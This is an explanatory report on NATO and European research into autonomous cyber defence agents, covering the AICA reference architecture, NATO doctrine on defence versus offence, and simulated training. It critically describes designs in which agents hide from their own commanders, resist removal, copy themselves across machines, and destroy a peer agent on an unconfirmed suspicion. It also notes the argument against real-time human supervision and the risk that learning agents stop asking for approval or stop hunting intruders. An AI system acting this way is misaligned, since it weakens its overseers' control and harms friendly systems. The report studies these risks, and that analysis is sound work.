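# Autonomous cyber agents in NATO and European defence research, and their possible use in offence

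## Who does this research and how defence is told apart from offence

Autonomous cyber agents are programs that watch a computer or network, choose a response to what they find and act on it with little or no human help. Defence laboratories, universities and companies in NATO and EU countries have worked on them since about 2016. Most of this work is on defending agents, which respond to intrusions. Researchers also build attacking agents (or red agents), which carry out the steps of an intrusion, often so that defenders can train against them.

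### A vehicle with malware aboard and no one to call

Researchers are studying how to protect a computer inside a military vehicle, ship or aircraft when hostile software is already running on it. They assume that nobody aboard knows how to deal with a cyberattack, and that there is no radio contact because the enemy has jammed the link or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection.

Kott, Théron and colleagues worked on this case for a NATO research group called IST-152 in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2019). Cyber defence usually relies on sensors that send data from each machine to a central site, where analysts and powerful systems look for intruders and repair the damage remotely. This doesn't work without a link. A crew in combat is unlikely to have the skill or time to take over, and an unmanned craft has no crew.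 Kott and colleagues therefore propose software that runs on the vehicle's own computers, looks for malware there and destroys or degrades it without waiting for instructions. Their reference architecture, AICA, is a common blueprint meant to let different nations build compatible versions of such an agent.

To support their claim that intruders will get in, Kott and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. This is decent evidence for that claim, but the rest of their scenario, which combines malware, jamming and an unskilled crew, is an assumption about a future war against a capable enemy.

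Their worked example is milder. Maintenance equipment carries malware into the computer that steers a parked vehicle. The malware then scans the internal network for open ports, the numbered channels on which programs accept connections, to find the system that handles orders and position reports. An agent on the steering computer detects the unplanned scan and alerts the agents on the other computers. The malware still changes a file on the second system, but when it tries the radio, the agent there is already blocking unauthorised configuration changes, and the hijack fails. The example is hypothetical, and in 2019 Kott and colleagues knew of no existing agent with the capabilities they described.

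### What an agent adds, and how much it may do alone

Signature detection, which means matching data against known patterns of attack, is by far the most common detection method in practice, according to *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a workshop that IST-152 held in Prague. This method depends on prior knowledge of the attack. Fixed scripts are similarly limited because they give a preset response to a preset trigger. The report places such scripts at one end of a scale of capability and systems that plan and learn at the other.

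An agent near the upper end keeps an estimate of the state of its surroundings, which it can never observe completely. It compares possible sequences of actions, including what to do if a step fails, and adjusts to new enemy techniques. On the vehicle, a script could respond to every unexpected scan by cutting the network connection. An agent should be able to take into account that the driver needs that connection, but it may get this wrong. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent can disable friendly software or corrupt important data, and argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an unopposed attack could cause.

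There are roughly three degrees of autonomy:

- **Advice.** The agent reports an intrusion and recommends a response, which a person carries out.
- **Action with approval.** The agent prepares the response and waits for a person to confirm it.
- **Action alone.** The agent responds by itself, within limits that people set beforehand.

One agent can move between these degrees of autonomy. In the AICA design, a human controller can observe, direct and change the agent's actions while the link holds, and the agent acts alone when the link fails. The Prague participants wanted either a person to keep the final say over decisions with lethal consequences or the agent to be physically separated from any weapon. They also expected standard classes of agent, so that an armed force could fix how much autonomy a given system has by restricting it to certain classes. The word "autonomous" gives little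 information by itself, because proposals also differ in the tasks they give an agent and the boundaries within which it operates, as CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* points out.

NATO has not said publicly what limits apply to autonomous defence once the link to the human is lost, the situation that motivates the research. In early 2026 a prospective bidder asked Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that leads the alliance's military experimentation, whether it had set such limits. The command replied in *RFI-ACT-SACT-26-26-Cyberspace Warfare Development and Experimentation Campaign* (2026) that it would discuss such details with a company selected to deliver a product. It did offer to supply, if needed, simulated rules of engagement that separate automated steps from those requiring human confirmation.

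### Who pays and who directs

IST-152 belonged to NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which answers to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body. The organization works mainly through a network of researchers whose own nations pay for them. Its *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) lists nearly 400 activities involving roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. A new activity needs the support of at least four nations, then the unanimous agreement of a technical committee, and then approval by a board of senior national research officials. A research task group lasts three years at most and usually produces a report, which nations can take up or ignore. The AICA report had contributors from the US Army's research laboratory, the French defence company Thales, several universities and the CCDCOE.

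The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn does research, training and exercises in technology, strategy, operations and law. By late 2023 every member of the alliance sponsored it and eight other nations contributed, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023). Its sponsors direct it. NATO accredits centres of this kind, but they are outside the NATO Command Structure, as CCDCOE (2022) notes, and the CCDCOE's authors do not speak for the alliance. Its work on offence, such as the yearly exercise Crossed Swords, is therefore weak evidence of what NATO's commanders may do.

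The NATO Communications and Information Agency buys and runs the alliance's networks as directed by the member states. It is closer to a customer for defensive agents than to a research group. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that the alliance now uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

National laboratories answer to their own ministries, and some have gone well beyond design work. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded a four-year programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, and the engineering company Frazer-Nash led its work on future concepts. The company's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2023) describes the aim as military platforms that defend and repair themselves, with an aspiration to "'Full Auto' Cyber Defence". Frazer-Nash (2025) reported that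 by the time the contract ended in March 2025, Dstl had agreed to collaborate on similar projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Britain, the United States and Canada also work together on CASTLE, a programme that trains AI to defend networks autonomously, according to ITPro's *UK, US, and Canadian defense agencies team up to drive cybersecurity research*.

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is an EU programme and is not part of NATO. The European Commission runs the fund, which pays companies and laboratories from several countries to develop defence technology jointly. One of its projects, AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent), is building prototype cyber defence agents.

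### Where doctrine draws the line

Nearly all these bodies describe their agents as defensive. The Prague workshop report mentions offence more openly than most, referring to possible "game-changers in the way cyber defense and offense are conducted". Judging such labels requires knowing what NATO means by them.

NATO's public definitions of defensive and offensive cyberspace operations are in its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), known as AJP-3.20. Defensive operations are defensive actions, in or through cyberspace, that preserve friendly freedom of action there. Offensive operations "project power to create effects which achieve military objectives". The difference is the commander's intent, so the same technique can count as either.

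AJP-3.20 also contains a second test, based on where the effect occurs, which is more useful for software than the first. NATO may itself defend its own systems and any others it is authorised to access. A member state must provide any effect NATO seeks beyond those systems, "irrespective of whether the intent is defensive or offensive". Three cases show how the two tests interact.

Deleting malware on one's own computer is destructive but still defensive under both tests, because its purpose is to keep a friendly system working and the action stays inside that system. AJP-3.20 lists the matching effects of neutralising malicious code (making it permanently harmless) and recovering (removing it and restoring the system). The AICA design is narrower, because it allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs (the own-host limit).

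**Scanning an attacker's server.** Suppose the agent traces the malware's traffic to a server abroad and probes it to see which ports are open. The purpose may be purely defensive, such as learning which addresses to block, but the server is outside any network NATO is authorised to enter. Whether the rule about place applies depends on whether a scan counts as an "effect", and AJP-3.20 does not settle this. Its list of effects includes exfiltration, which means obtaining information through unauthorised access, but a simple port scan only records which ports respond. The scan probably fits better under intelligence, reconnaissance and surveillance in cyberspace, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's more recent *2026 HQ SACT Cyberspace Warfare Development & Experimentation Campaign* (2026) lists next to defence and offence. Yet if a commander ordered it to prepare an attack on the server,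 the same scan would be a step in an offensive operation.

Whether disabling the attacker's server is defence or offence is open to argument. If the server is directing an attack on NATO at that moment, shutting it down would end the attack, and AJP-3.20 lists terminating ongoing malicious activity among the aims of defence. But the effect falls on someone else's machine, so a member state would have to provide it under either label. If the server turns out to be a hijacked computer inside a NATO network, NATO could switch it off itself.

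Designers can restrict where an agent operates much more easily than what it is used for. A program can check whether an address is on a list of authorised machines, but not what a commander intends. Removing the address check takes only a small change to the software.

AJP-3.20 is a limited guide. It dates from January 2020, although Allied Command Transformation still referred bidders to it in March 2026 when one asked for NATO's doctrine on offensive operations. It also governs alliance operations, while most military vehicles belong to nations with their own rules. The Royal Danish Defence College, for example, has published a national doctrine that covers both offensive and defensive operations and takes precedence over NATO's where they differ.

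### Sovereign cyber effects

NATO handles the third case through Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as disabling an enemy air-defence network for one hour, and a member state decides whether to provide it. If it agrees, its own forces plan and carry out the operation with their own tools, and NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre helps fit the result into the wider campaign. NATO C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026) stresses that states take part case by case, without handing over capabilities or command authority. Under AJP-3.20, every offensive operation takes this route as a general rule, and only the North Atlantic Council can approve an exception.

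This is why individual allies hold the offensive tools. Crowther (2026), in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, states that almost all cyber capabilities belong to member states and that NATO itself conducts no offensive cyber operations. States have practical reasons not to share these tools. Sharing one with thirty other governments gives it many more chances to leak. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* points out that an adversary can copy or reverse-engineer a cyber weapon, and that the weapon loses its value once the adversary repairs the flaw it exploits.

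NATO's Allied Command Transformation excludes the development of cyber effects from its 2026 call for experiments as a matter of NATO policy, and names the integration of effects from third parties as its "core interest". A table in the same call lists the "development and integration" of cyber effects among possible topics, but the explicit exclusion should carry more weight than a loosely worded table entry.

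Under SCEPVA, national governments would probably be the ones to reuse defensive work for offensive operations. Some of the governments that send researchers to NATO's task groups also run offensive cyber units, and nothing in SCEPVA prevents them from using a published design in their own operations. This doesn't show that any of them has done so, and it is hard to check whether they have. When a bidder asked about problems in coordinating sovereign effects, Allied Command Transformation replied that the details were too highly classified for the exchange.

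### The work from 2016 to 2026

- **September 2016:** IST-152 begins.
- **October 2017:** The group holds its Prague workshop, and NATO approves the principles for sovereign cyber effects.
- **September 2019:** Release 2.0 of the AICA design appears, a month before IST-152 ends.
- **January 2020:** NATO issues AJP-3.20.
- **2021:** Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme starts.
- **December 2024:** AIDA starts, with an end date of May 2028.
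- **March 2025:** The Dstl programme ends.
- **September 2025:** The first documented autonomous cyberattack takes place, by the dating in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a US Army Cyber Institute paper.
- **March 2026:** Allied Command Transformation's call for cyberspace experiments, which covers AI agents, closes.
- **November 2026:** CCDCOE runs Crossed Swords 2026 in Tallinn.

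## How NATO's reference agent senses, plans and acts

The IST-152 group took the standard AI textbook model of an intelligent agent as its first assumption, then worked through use cases to see what a cyber defender would need (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018, *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*). Scientists from 11 countries took part between September 2016 and September 2019 (Théron and Kott, 2019, *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*). Two short papers from the Prague workshop became appendices to the final design, Release 2.0.

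Release 2.0 labels much of its content as hypothesis. It doesn't choose between one complete agent, a swarm of complete agents, and a group of specialised agents that each perform one function. Different people wrote its chapters, and they disagree in places, including on the limits of what an agent may do.

They do agree that the agent's purpose is to find malware that has already got in. Kott and colleagues contrast AICA, which does not look for vulnerabilities, with the programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition in which software found and repaired flaws in other software.

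### The stored models

Everything the agent does depends on four stores of information:

- **World model.** This describes the agent itself, the system it defends and the likely threats, in both healthy and damaged conditions.
- **Current state and history.** This records how far the present situation departs from the intended one, along with past states and the results of past actions.
- **World dynamics.** These are rules of change. Given a state and an event or action, they predict the next state and attach a confidence estimate.
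- **Goals.** These define the agent's mission and the limits on what it may do.

The minimum data an agent needs on a vehicle is fairly modest: a record of network connections, system logs, performance measurements, a list of normal behaviour, and a list of nearby machines with the probability that each is compromised. Kott and colleagues think a baseline of normal behaviour can be established because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. This is plausible for the computers that steer a vehicle, but less so for a headquarters network, where people install programs and change their habits.

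The world dynamics store is the hardest to fill. It holds rules such as what happens to the rest of the vehicle when a given program stops, which someone has to know or the agent has to learn. The agent could calculate these rules itself if it has enough memory and processing power, or download them if it has a connection.

### Sensing and identifying the state of the world

The sensing function takes in data about the agent's integrity, the host computer's files and logs, and network traffic. It converts the data to a common format, links related items and removes duplicates. This cleaning is partly a security measure, because an enemy may feed the agent false or useless data.

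In a second step, the agent compares the cleaned data with the stored models. It labels files and processes as friendly or hostile and looks for anomalies. It also checks whether it is running inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs), because either could mean that an enemy is studying how the agent works. It then produces an updated picture of the situation, with a list of traces that suggest an intrusion. If the situation looks bad enough, the agent begins planning.

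The chapter on sensing presents another version of the infected vehicle case, in which the agent does worse. It misses the original infection, but then detects an unusual connection from the steering computer to the system that handles orders and marks both as suspect. When that system's files change, it raises the level of suspicion. It also detects the connection to the radio. But when the malware takes over the radio, the entry for what the agent senses reads "No information", and its model of the world does not change. The agent gives the steering computer its highest probability of compromise only when the vehicle begins to respond strangely.

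Sensing can also expose the agent. A program normally has to go through the operating system to read a file, and malware may intercept the request. Kott and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent sense only on demand when it needs to hide. They admit that such an agent may cut itself off from outside orders.

### Planning and choosing an action

The agent plans using two functions. The first, *f*<sub>a</sub>, takes the current state and returns the actions feasible in it. The second, *f*<sub>w</sub>, takes a state and an action and returns the states that could follow, possibly with probabilities. The agent applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures.

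In the paper's example, a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and the agent has detected an unfamiliar radio transmission. The function *f*<sub>a</sub> returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. For the second option, *f*<sub>w</sub> predicts that a weapon system may malfunction. The agent then applies both functions to that predicted state and repeats this process until it has a complete plan.

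The tree grows very quickly because a practical agent is expected to have thousands of possible actions. With 1,000 actions and a single outcome for each, three steps give a billion paths, so the agent has to discard most of them without examining them. A trained neural network could replace the tree, but it would be harder to check why the network ranked one plan above another.

Action selection then scores the plans against the agent's goals, weighing effectiveness, speed and risk. It removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds precautions. In combat, the agent takes one of the first plans to arrive, while in a parked vehicle it can wait for better ones. After each action, it can plan again from the state that resulted.

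The agent's choice of action depends heavily on circumstances. If a parked vehicle faces a known attack that cannot succeed because its software is already patched, the agent's priority is to find out who is attacking, so it plants a fake password file and watches whether anyone opens it. If the agent instead finds a changed system file during combat, it restores the file from a backup. The authors also consider letting an idle agent open and close ports on its own vehicle to learn the effects, though they call this inappropriate for most military situations.

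Théron and Kott point out that many learning methods, including reinforcement learning, treat a decision as a single response to a single state, while an opponent plans several moves ahead. For example, deleting one piece of malware may prompt the enemy to activate something worse. A deeper tree would help only if the agent could predict the enemy's replies, and Release 2.0 has no tested model of the enemy.

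### Carrying out the action

The execution function receives the chosen plan and the technical configuration of the host. It has administrator privileges, so it can install and remove programs, change settings and manage user accounts. It can also scan for malware and check whether important files have changed. Each action should either finish completely or have no effect, since a half-finished repair could leave the computer worse off.

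The agent then checks whether the action ran and whether it had the intended effect. A deletion might succeed but also disable a program that the crew needs. If either check fails, the agent adjusts the action or consults other agents or people. Release 2.0 leaves open how an agent should revise a whole plan while carrying it out.

The agent's techniques include what the chapter calls active defence, which means slowing down and studying an intruder. The agent can set up fake files and services, move real services to different ports, and open a covert channel to other agents. The chapter gives the purposes of active defence as "annoyance, attribution, and, under some circumstances, even attack". None of the techniques it lists damages another computer, and it never defines the circumstances or what it means by attack, so the passage is too vague to count as a plan for an offensive capability.

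### Collaborating with other agents

An agent can ask for help when it cannot identify a threat, lacks computing power or needs to coordinate a response. It first finds other agents, checks their identities and learns what each can do. It then sends a proposal, which the other agent can accept, reject or answer with a different one.

Suppose agent A finds that a program is malicious and warns agent B, which runs the same program. B may stop the program at once, finish its current task first, offer to stop the program if A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the warning. Kott and colleagues give no reason for allowing B this much freedom. This freedom could help when B knows something about its own host that A does not, but it also allows B to ignore a correct warning.

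A similar procedure covers human control. The agent asks the control node, a command post staffed by people or run by software, whether to delete a suspicious program. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks whether it can obey and reports the result. If no answer comes, the agent decides on its own.

Messages between agents can reveal where they are. An enemy could also introduce fake agents to influence a group decision, or take over a real one and spread false information through it. The authors propose encryption, shared keys and hardware that verifies an agent's software at startup, but note that this check does not detect later attacks.

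### Learning

The learning function takes in the agent's actions and observations and revises the stored models. The authors divide experience into episodes, each written as

E = ({a<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>1</sub>}, {a<sub>2</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>}, …; V),

where each *a* is an action, each *e* is what the agent observed next, and *V* is a score for the resulting situation.

The simplest method is to look for a precedent. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and its goal is a score of at least 0.75. If its memory contains an episode with actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 and a score of 0.83, it takes actions 6 and 52 next. A second method uses a neural network trained to predict a score for each possible next action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In a third, the agent learns the scoring rule from examples of good behaviour.

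The scores are a weak point. In the paper's example, experts give each observation a number for how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and the agent adds these up as a penalty. The paper calls this "not really workable". One problem is that a decoy that catches an intruder produces an alert, which lowers the score, so an agent trained this way could learn to stop looking for intruders.

Learning also takes spare computing power that a vehicle may not have. Kott and colleagues therefore consider three arrangements: no learning during a mission, learning that only gathers information for later, and full learning that can change the agent's behaviour and even its goals. Full learning adapts best to a new enemy technique, but it is also the hardest to certify because it changes the agent after testers have approved it.

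### Twenty-eight seconds with one agent

Appendix A of Release 2.0 shows most of these functions working together in a scenario. An agent called Blue-17 defends a device such as a soldier's phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend neighbouring devices, and Blue-C2 is the control node. Red-35 is enemy malware. The times are invented to show the sequence.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 starts watching network traffic and logs. |
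| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device. Blue-17 does not notice. |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins its work. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity. |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions. |
| 3 | No answer has come. Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23. |
| 5 | Both receive the request. |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for replies. |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications. |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature. |
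| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code. |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself to Blue-23's device. |

Blue-17 quickly detects the malware, Red-35, then spends almost ten seconds seeking confirmation from another source before doing anything destructive. When none comes, it chooses a fairly cautious response and isolates Red-35 in a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe the malware.

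Blue-17 treats its fellow agent Blue-23 more harshly. Blue-23's late reply has a digital signature that fails verification, so Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later it acts as though this were certain. An enemy could have caused the bad signature, but so could damage to the message as it crossed a contested network. In the timeline, Blue-17 neither sends Blue-23 a second request nor asks Blue-19 or Blue-C2 about it.

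In the same scenario, Blue-17's requests to Blue-C2 went unanswered. The paper also warns that an agent that learns from experience might conclude that asking is pointless, and it calls for limits on learning to prevent this.

### Stealth, deception and survival without contact

Several of AICA's requirements resemble those of the malware it hunts. The agent must persist on its host, avoid detection, deceive its opponent, protect itself from removal, work without outside help and, in exceptional cases, move to another machine. It needs these abilities because malware that knows about the agent will try to destroy it first.

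In Release 2.0, Blue-17 encrypts its request to the control node, splits it into small pieces, hides them in ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The node's address changes over time according to a rule that all the agents know, which makes it hard for the enemy to find. Criminals who run botnets, networks of hijacked computers, use similar methods to keep in touch with their software. Theron and colleagues list botnet technology among the related research, as an example of a network of agents.

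Appendix A protects the agent by placing it outside the operating system it defends, separated at the hardware level. Malware that controls the operating system could then neither see the agent nor feed it false information. The agent would still run on the same device, because one elsewhere on the network could not inspect the device's files. Theron and colleagues add that an agent under attack might relocate, switch to a safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy itself.

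These requirements conflict. An agent that hides well is harder for its own commanders to supervise. If it works with its neighbours, an enemy might detect the messages it sends, but if it stays silent it may miss a warning. An agent with enough stored knowledge to work alone uses more memory, which makes it easier to find. Kott and colleagues leave these compromises to whoever builds the agent.

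### The own-host limit and a mobile agent

The opening chapter of Release 2.0 permits destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, "only on the computer where the agent resides" and subject to rules of engagement. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023), the introduction to a book-length guide, repeats the restriction to the agent's own computer almost word for word.

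The limit on where the agent may act covers only destructive actions, so it does not stop the agent from scanning another machine or sending it false information. The limit is also missing from the design's list of requirements, under which the agent must be able to delete software and data by itself "while observing the specified rules of engagement". A company that built from the list alone would find no restriction on where the agent could do this.

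The agent's ability to move weakens this limit further. It may copy itself to another friendly computer under "exceptional and well-specified conditions", but no chapter specifies those conditions. The copy then resides on that computer, so the limit allows it to delete things there. The limit therefore restricts what each copy can do from where it is, but the outer boundary for the copies as a group is the friendly network. As long as they stay inside that network, their actions still count as defensive under both tests in NATO's doctrine.

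Blue-17 seems to break even this version of the rule, because it neutralises Blue-23 at 28 seconds but does not arrive on that device until 28.3 seconds. One reading avoids the conflict. Blue-17 sends an encrypted package to a program already installed on the other device, and that program checks Blue-17's credentials before allowing the overwriting, much as when an administrator updates a remote computer. But the timeline lists the quarantine or destruction of Blue-23's code as Blue-17's own action, and on either reading, one agent's judgement leads to the removal of another machine's defender. The most likely explanation for the inconsistency is that nobody reconciled the appendix, which consists of excerpts from a separate journal article, with the opening chapter.

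An example in another appendix avoids the own-host limit. Malware uses a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. The defender finds the attacker's account name and submits a large number of wrong results under it, until the organisation that runs the mining bans the account. This affects an account held with a third party, but the defender deletes nothing on anyone else's computer. The limit, read literally, would allow this, though a military lawyer might well object.

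Kott and colleagues acknowledge that self-copying software has a bad history, citing the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet, and Stuxnet, which spread beyond its target. They propose requiring a vote among several machines before an agent may move, and rules that make an agent delete itself if it finds that it has left its network. They say that these safeguards need more research. The published own-host limit is a policy, and no chapter describes a mechanism to enforce it.

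They also reject the comparison with "good viruses", an old and much criticised idea for software that spreads by itself to repair computers. In 2019 they argued that AICA moves only between authorised machines and that only armed forces would use it. In 2023 Kott kept the first argument but also applied the design to self-driving cars and industrial robots, so the second no longer holds.

### The risk that the agent breaks what it defends

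The authors warn that an agent may "break" the friendly computer, and that careful design can reduce this risk but not remove it. They argue for accepting the risk because the malware may do worse if the agent does nothing. This amounts to comparing expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss the agent's action would prevent if it is, and *C* the expected damage from the action itself. Acting makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. In combat *L* can be very large, which favours action even when the threat is uncertain.

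The comparison is sound, but it depends on numbers that the agent may not have. *C* can be large in combat too, as in the example where shutting down a radio disables a weapon. False alarms also matter, because real attacks are rare compared with ordinary events. An agent that wrongly flags one harmless event in ten thousand will still raise many false alarms on a busy network. Appendix A notes that a false alarm could block a message that the mission depends on.

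Kott argues against relying on human supervision as a safeguard during an attack. He compares the agent to a self-driving car whose passenger rarely drives any more and is probably worse than the car at avoiding a pedestrian who steps into the road. People are at a greater disadvantage in cyber defence, because events happen too fast and involve too much data. Kott would instead have people set the agent's goals, choose its training examples, test it, and adjust its limits between incidents.

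This argument is convincing for decisions that take milliseconds, but less so for others. Blue-17 had time to wait ten seconds for advice, and a person with a link to it could at least have questioned the attack on Blue-23. The 2023 guide, which describes AICA as "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw", does not fully settle whether people should intervene. According to its chapter on risk, human intervention in real time may increase the harm, but according to its chapter on human interaction, operators are expected to oversee, approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit.

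### How an agent's purpose limits its abilities

In Appendix B, which began as a paper at the Prague workshop, Thomas and Drašar argue that an agent's job determines which functions it needs, while the conditions of use limit how capable it can be.

An agent in a building has power, cooling, computing capacity and a steady connection, so it is limited mainly by the state of machine learning. An agent in a vehicle or missile has less of all of these. Thomas and Drašar also expect it to sit at one central point in the vehicle, because intelligent software spread across every subsystem would be hard to get approved.

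The case for autonomy is strongest on a vehicle without radio contact, but the agent also has the fewest resources there, which is awkward for the whole project. Thomas and Drašar even consider it debatable whether an autonomous agent is worth the extra training and certification for some systems with unreliable links.

For systems whose failure would have severe consequences, the NATO researchers suggest three possible precautions. Developers could prove mathematically what an agent will and will not do. They could test it in enough trials to give reasonable confidence. They could also install three different agents and act only on the majority's choice. Voting protects against an error in one agent, but it takes more computing power, and agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

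Computing has become cheaper and small devices more powerful since 2017, so the upper limit has probably risen. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future* (2018) already mentions an autonomous agent installed on a quadcopter.

### The smallest agent, and two partial ones

Appendix C, also from Prague, describes AGENTX, the simplest system that would still count as an agent. Its one task is to manage honeypots in a cloud computing system that runs database, application and web servers. It works from the hypervisor, the software that controls all the virtual servers. It can start and stop honeypots, plant fake files, quarantine suspicious files and call for help. If a situation needs a stronger response, it has to ask another agent or a person.

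AGENTX learns from a reward, *R*, with three parts:

R = a × (attacks on honeypots ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed or used ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls for help ÷ false calls for help)

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the weight of each part of the reward. Suppose all three equal 1, intruders attack the honeypots eight times and the real servers twice, the agent uses a tenth of the available resources, and it makes three justified calls for help and one false one. The reward is 8/2 − 0.1 + 3/1, or 6.9. The agent earns a high reward when it diverts attackers using few resources and rarely makes false calls for help.

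The reward formula divides by zero if nobody attacks the real servers or if the agent makes no false calls. That is easy to fix, but choosing the three weights is harder, because a high value for *c* could produce an agent that waits until it is certain before calling for help, and so calls too late.

AGENTX is a design for a demonstration and omits encryption and self-protection for simplicity. Two other appendices describe systems that were partly built by 2019. One of these, AHEAD, places decoy services beside real ones and logs every interaction with them. The decoys existed as a prototype, but the controller that would choose how to rearrange them was still in development.

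The other system, AMDS, deceives malware by changing the features of the computer that the malware depends on. It identifies these features by running the malware in a way that explores many of its possible paths. The prototype recognised malware that steals saved passwords for file servers, then planted a false password that would lead the attacker to a decoy server. This was its only deception plan, and it detected only malware already known to it. Both systems perform only a few of AICA's functions and are far less capable than the agent in the vehicle scenario.

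### From the 2019 challenges to the later task groups

When IST-152 ended, Théron and Kott listed 12 technical challenges that remained:

- **Engineering:** completing the reference architecture, which they called very preliminary; building and certifying agents; testing them at realistic scale; fitting them onto existing systems; and letting them adapt their own code.
- **Decision-making:** modelling cyber battles; making good individual decisions; deciding as a group; learning within limited memory; and working with people and control centres.
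- **Resilience:** staying hidden and surviving attack; and telling friendly agents from hostile ones.

They expected no daily military use for another 10 to 15 years, or until between 2029 and 2034. Release 2.0's roadmap is somewhat shorter, at eight or nine years, but only leads to working prototypes. In its first phase, an agent's repair plans would compete with those of experienced human defenders. In the second, the agent would have to recover after the enemy changed its methods. In the third, a group of agents would solve a problem that none could solve alone.

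The 2019 list deliberately set aside ethical, legal and social questions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a more recent list, gives them much more weight. It groups its problems under technical limitations, lack of trust between operators and agents, weak governance, and the danger that dual-use agents will escalate a conflict. It dates the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025. If that date is right, attackers achieved autonomy several years before the date in the defenders' own forecast.

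An international working group continued the AICA project after IST-152. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, says that its own Nate Evans leads the group. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group spent 2021 building a prototype, AICAproto21, from open-source components. In a self-contained demonstration, the prototype responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action. This shows that the parts can work together, but not that the agent can defeat a capable opponent. An Argonne prototype later advised some teams in a 2022 NATO exercise. The slides for *The road to autonomous cybersecurity* link to the group's code repository on GitHub.

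The 2023 guide fills several gaps in the original design, with chapters on restoring a system after an attack, camouflage, testing, and commanding an operation with many agents. Kott also wants a clear procedure for passing control between the agent and a remote centre, so that the two do not interfere with each other. When there is no time to plan, he would let the agent fall back on simple rules that link a condition to an action. That would bring it close to the fixed scripts it was supposed to improve on.

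Two later NATO task groups, IST-162 and IST-196, work on the networks that connect allied forces rather than on a single vehicle. Their subject is Protected Core Networking, a method for nations to link their military networks securely and share data. *Toward Autonomous Cyber Defense for Protected Core Networking* makes the familiar argument for automation that there are too many events for people to handle and too few defenders near the front.

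*Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023) describes the two groups' design, which divides the work between two kinds of agent. One monitors and controls physical links and data routing inside a nation's part of the shared core. The other deals with connections and applications in the user networks attached to the core. The groups also examined how someone might misuse these agents, and planned a virtual laboratory to test them.

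Limiting an agent to its own host is less useful in this new setting, because an agent that controls the routing of data can cut off other machines without deleting anything on them. On a network shared by several allies, one nation's agent could interrupt another nation's traffic by mistake. Its limits would therefore have to cover the connections it can block as well as the computers it can alter.

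## How defending agents are trained in simulated networks

The AICA design outlines several ways an agent might learn but does not choose between them. Most projects since then have used reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that lead to the most reward over time. It makes thousands of mistakes while learning, so researchers train it in a simulator rather than on a working military network. How useful the agent is afterwards depends on how closely the simulator resembles the network the agent has to defend.

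### States, actions and rewards

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard definitions. Their paper grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They treat network defence as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- **States, *S*.** A state is the full condition of the network, including which machines an intruder controls.
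- **Actions, *A*.** These are the moves open to the defender, such as scanning or restoring a machine.
- **Transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).** These give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.
- **Rewards, *R*.** After each step the agent receives a number, which is usually a penalty in cyber defence.
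- **Discount factor, γ.** This number between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

The discounted sum of rewards after time *t* is the return:

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t+1</sub> + γr<sub>t+2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>t+3</sub> + …

A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[G<sub>t</sub>]. With the discount factor γ set to 0.99, a common choice, a penalty 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same penalty now.

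A defender sees only alerts and logs, which may be wrong, so the full model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each given the state and action.

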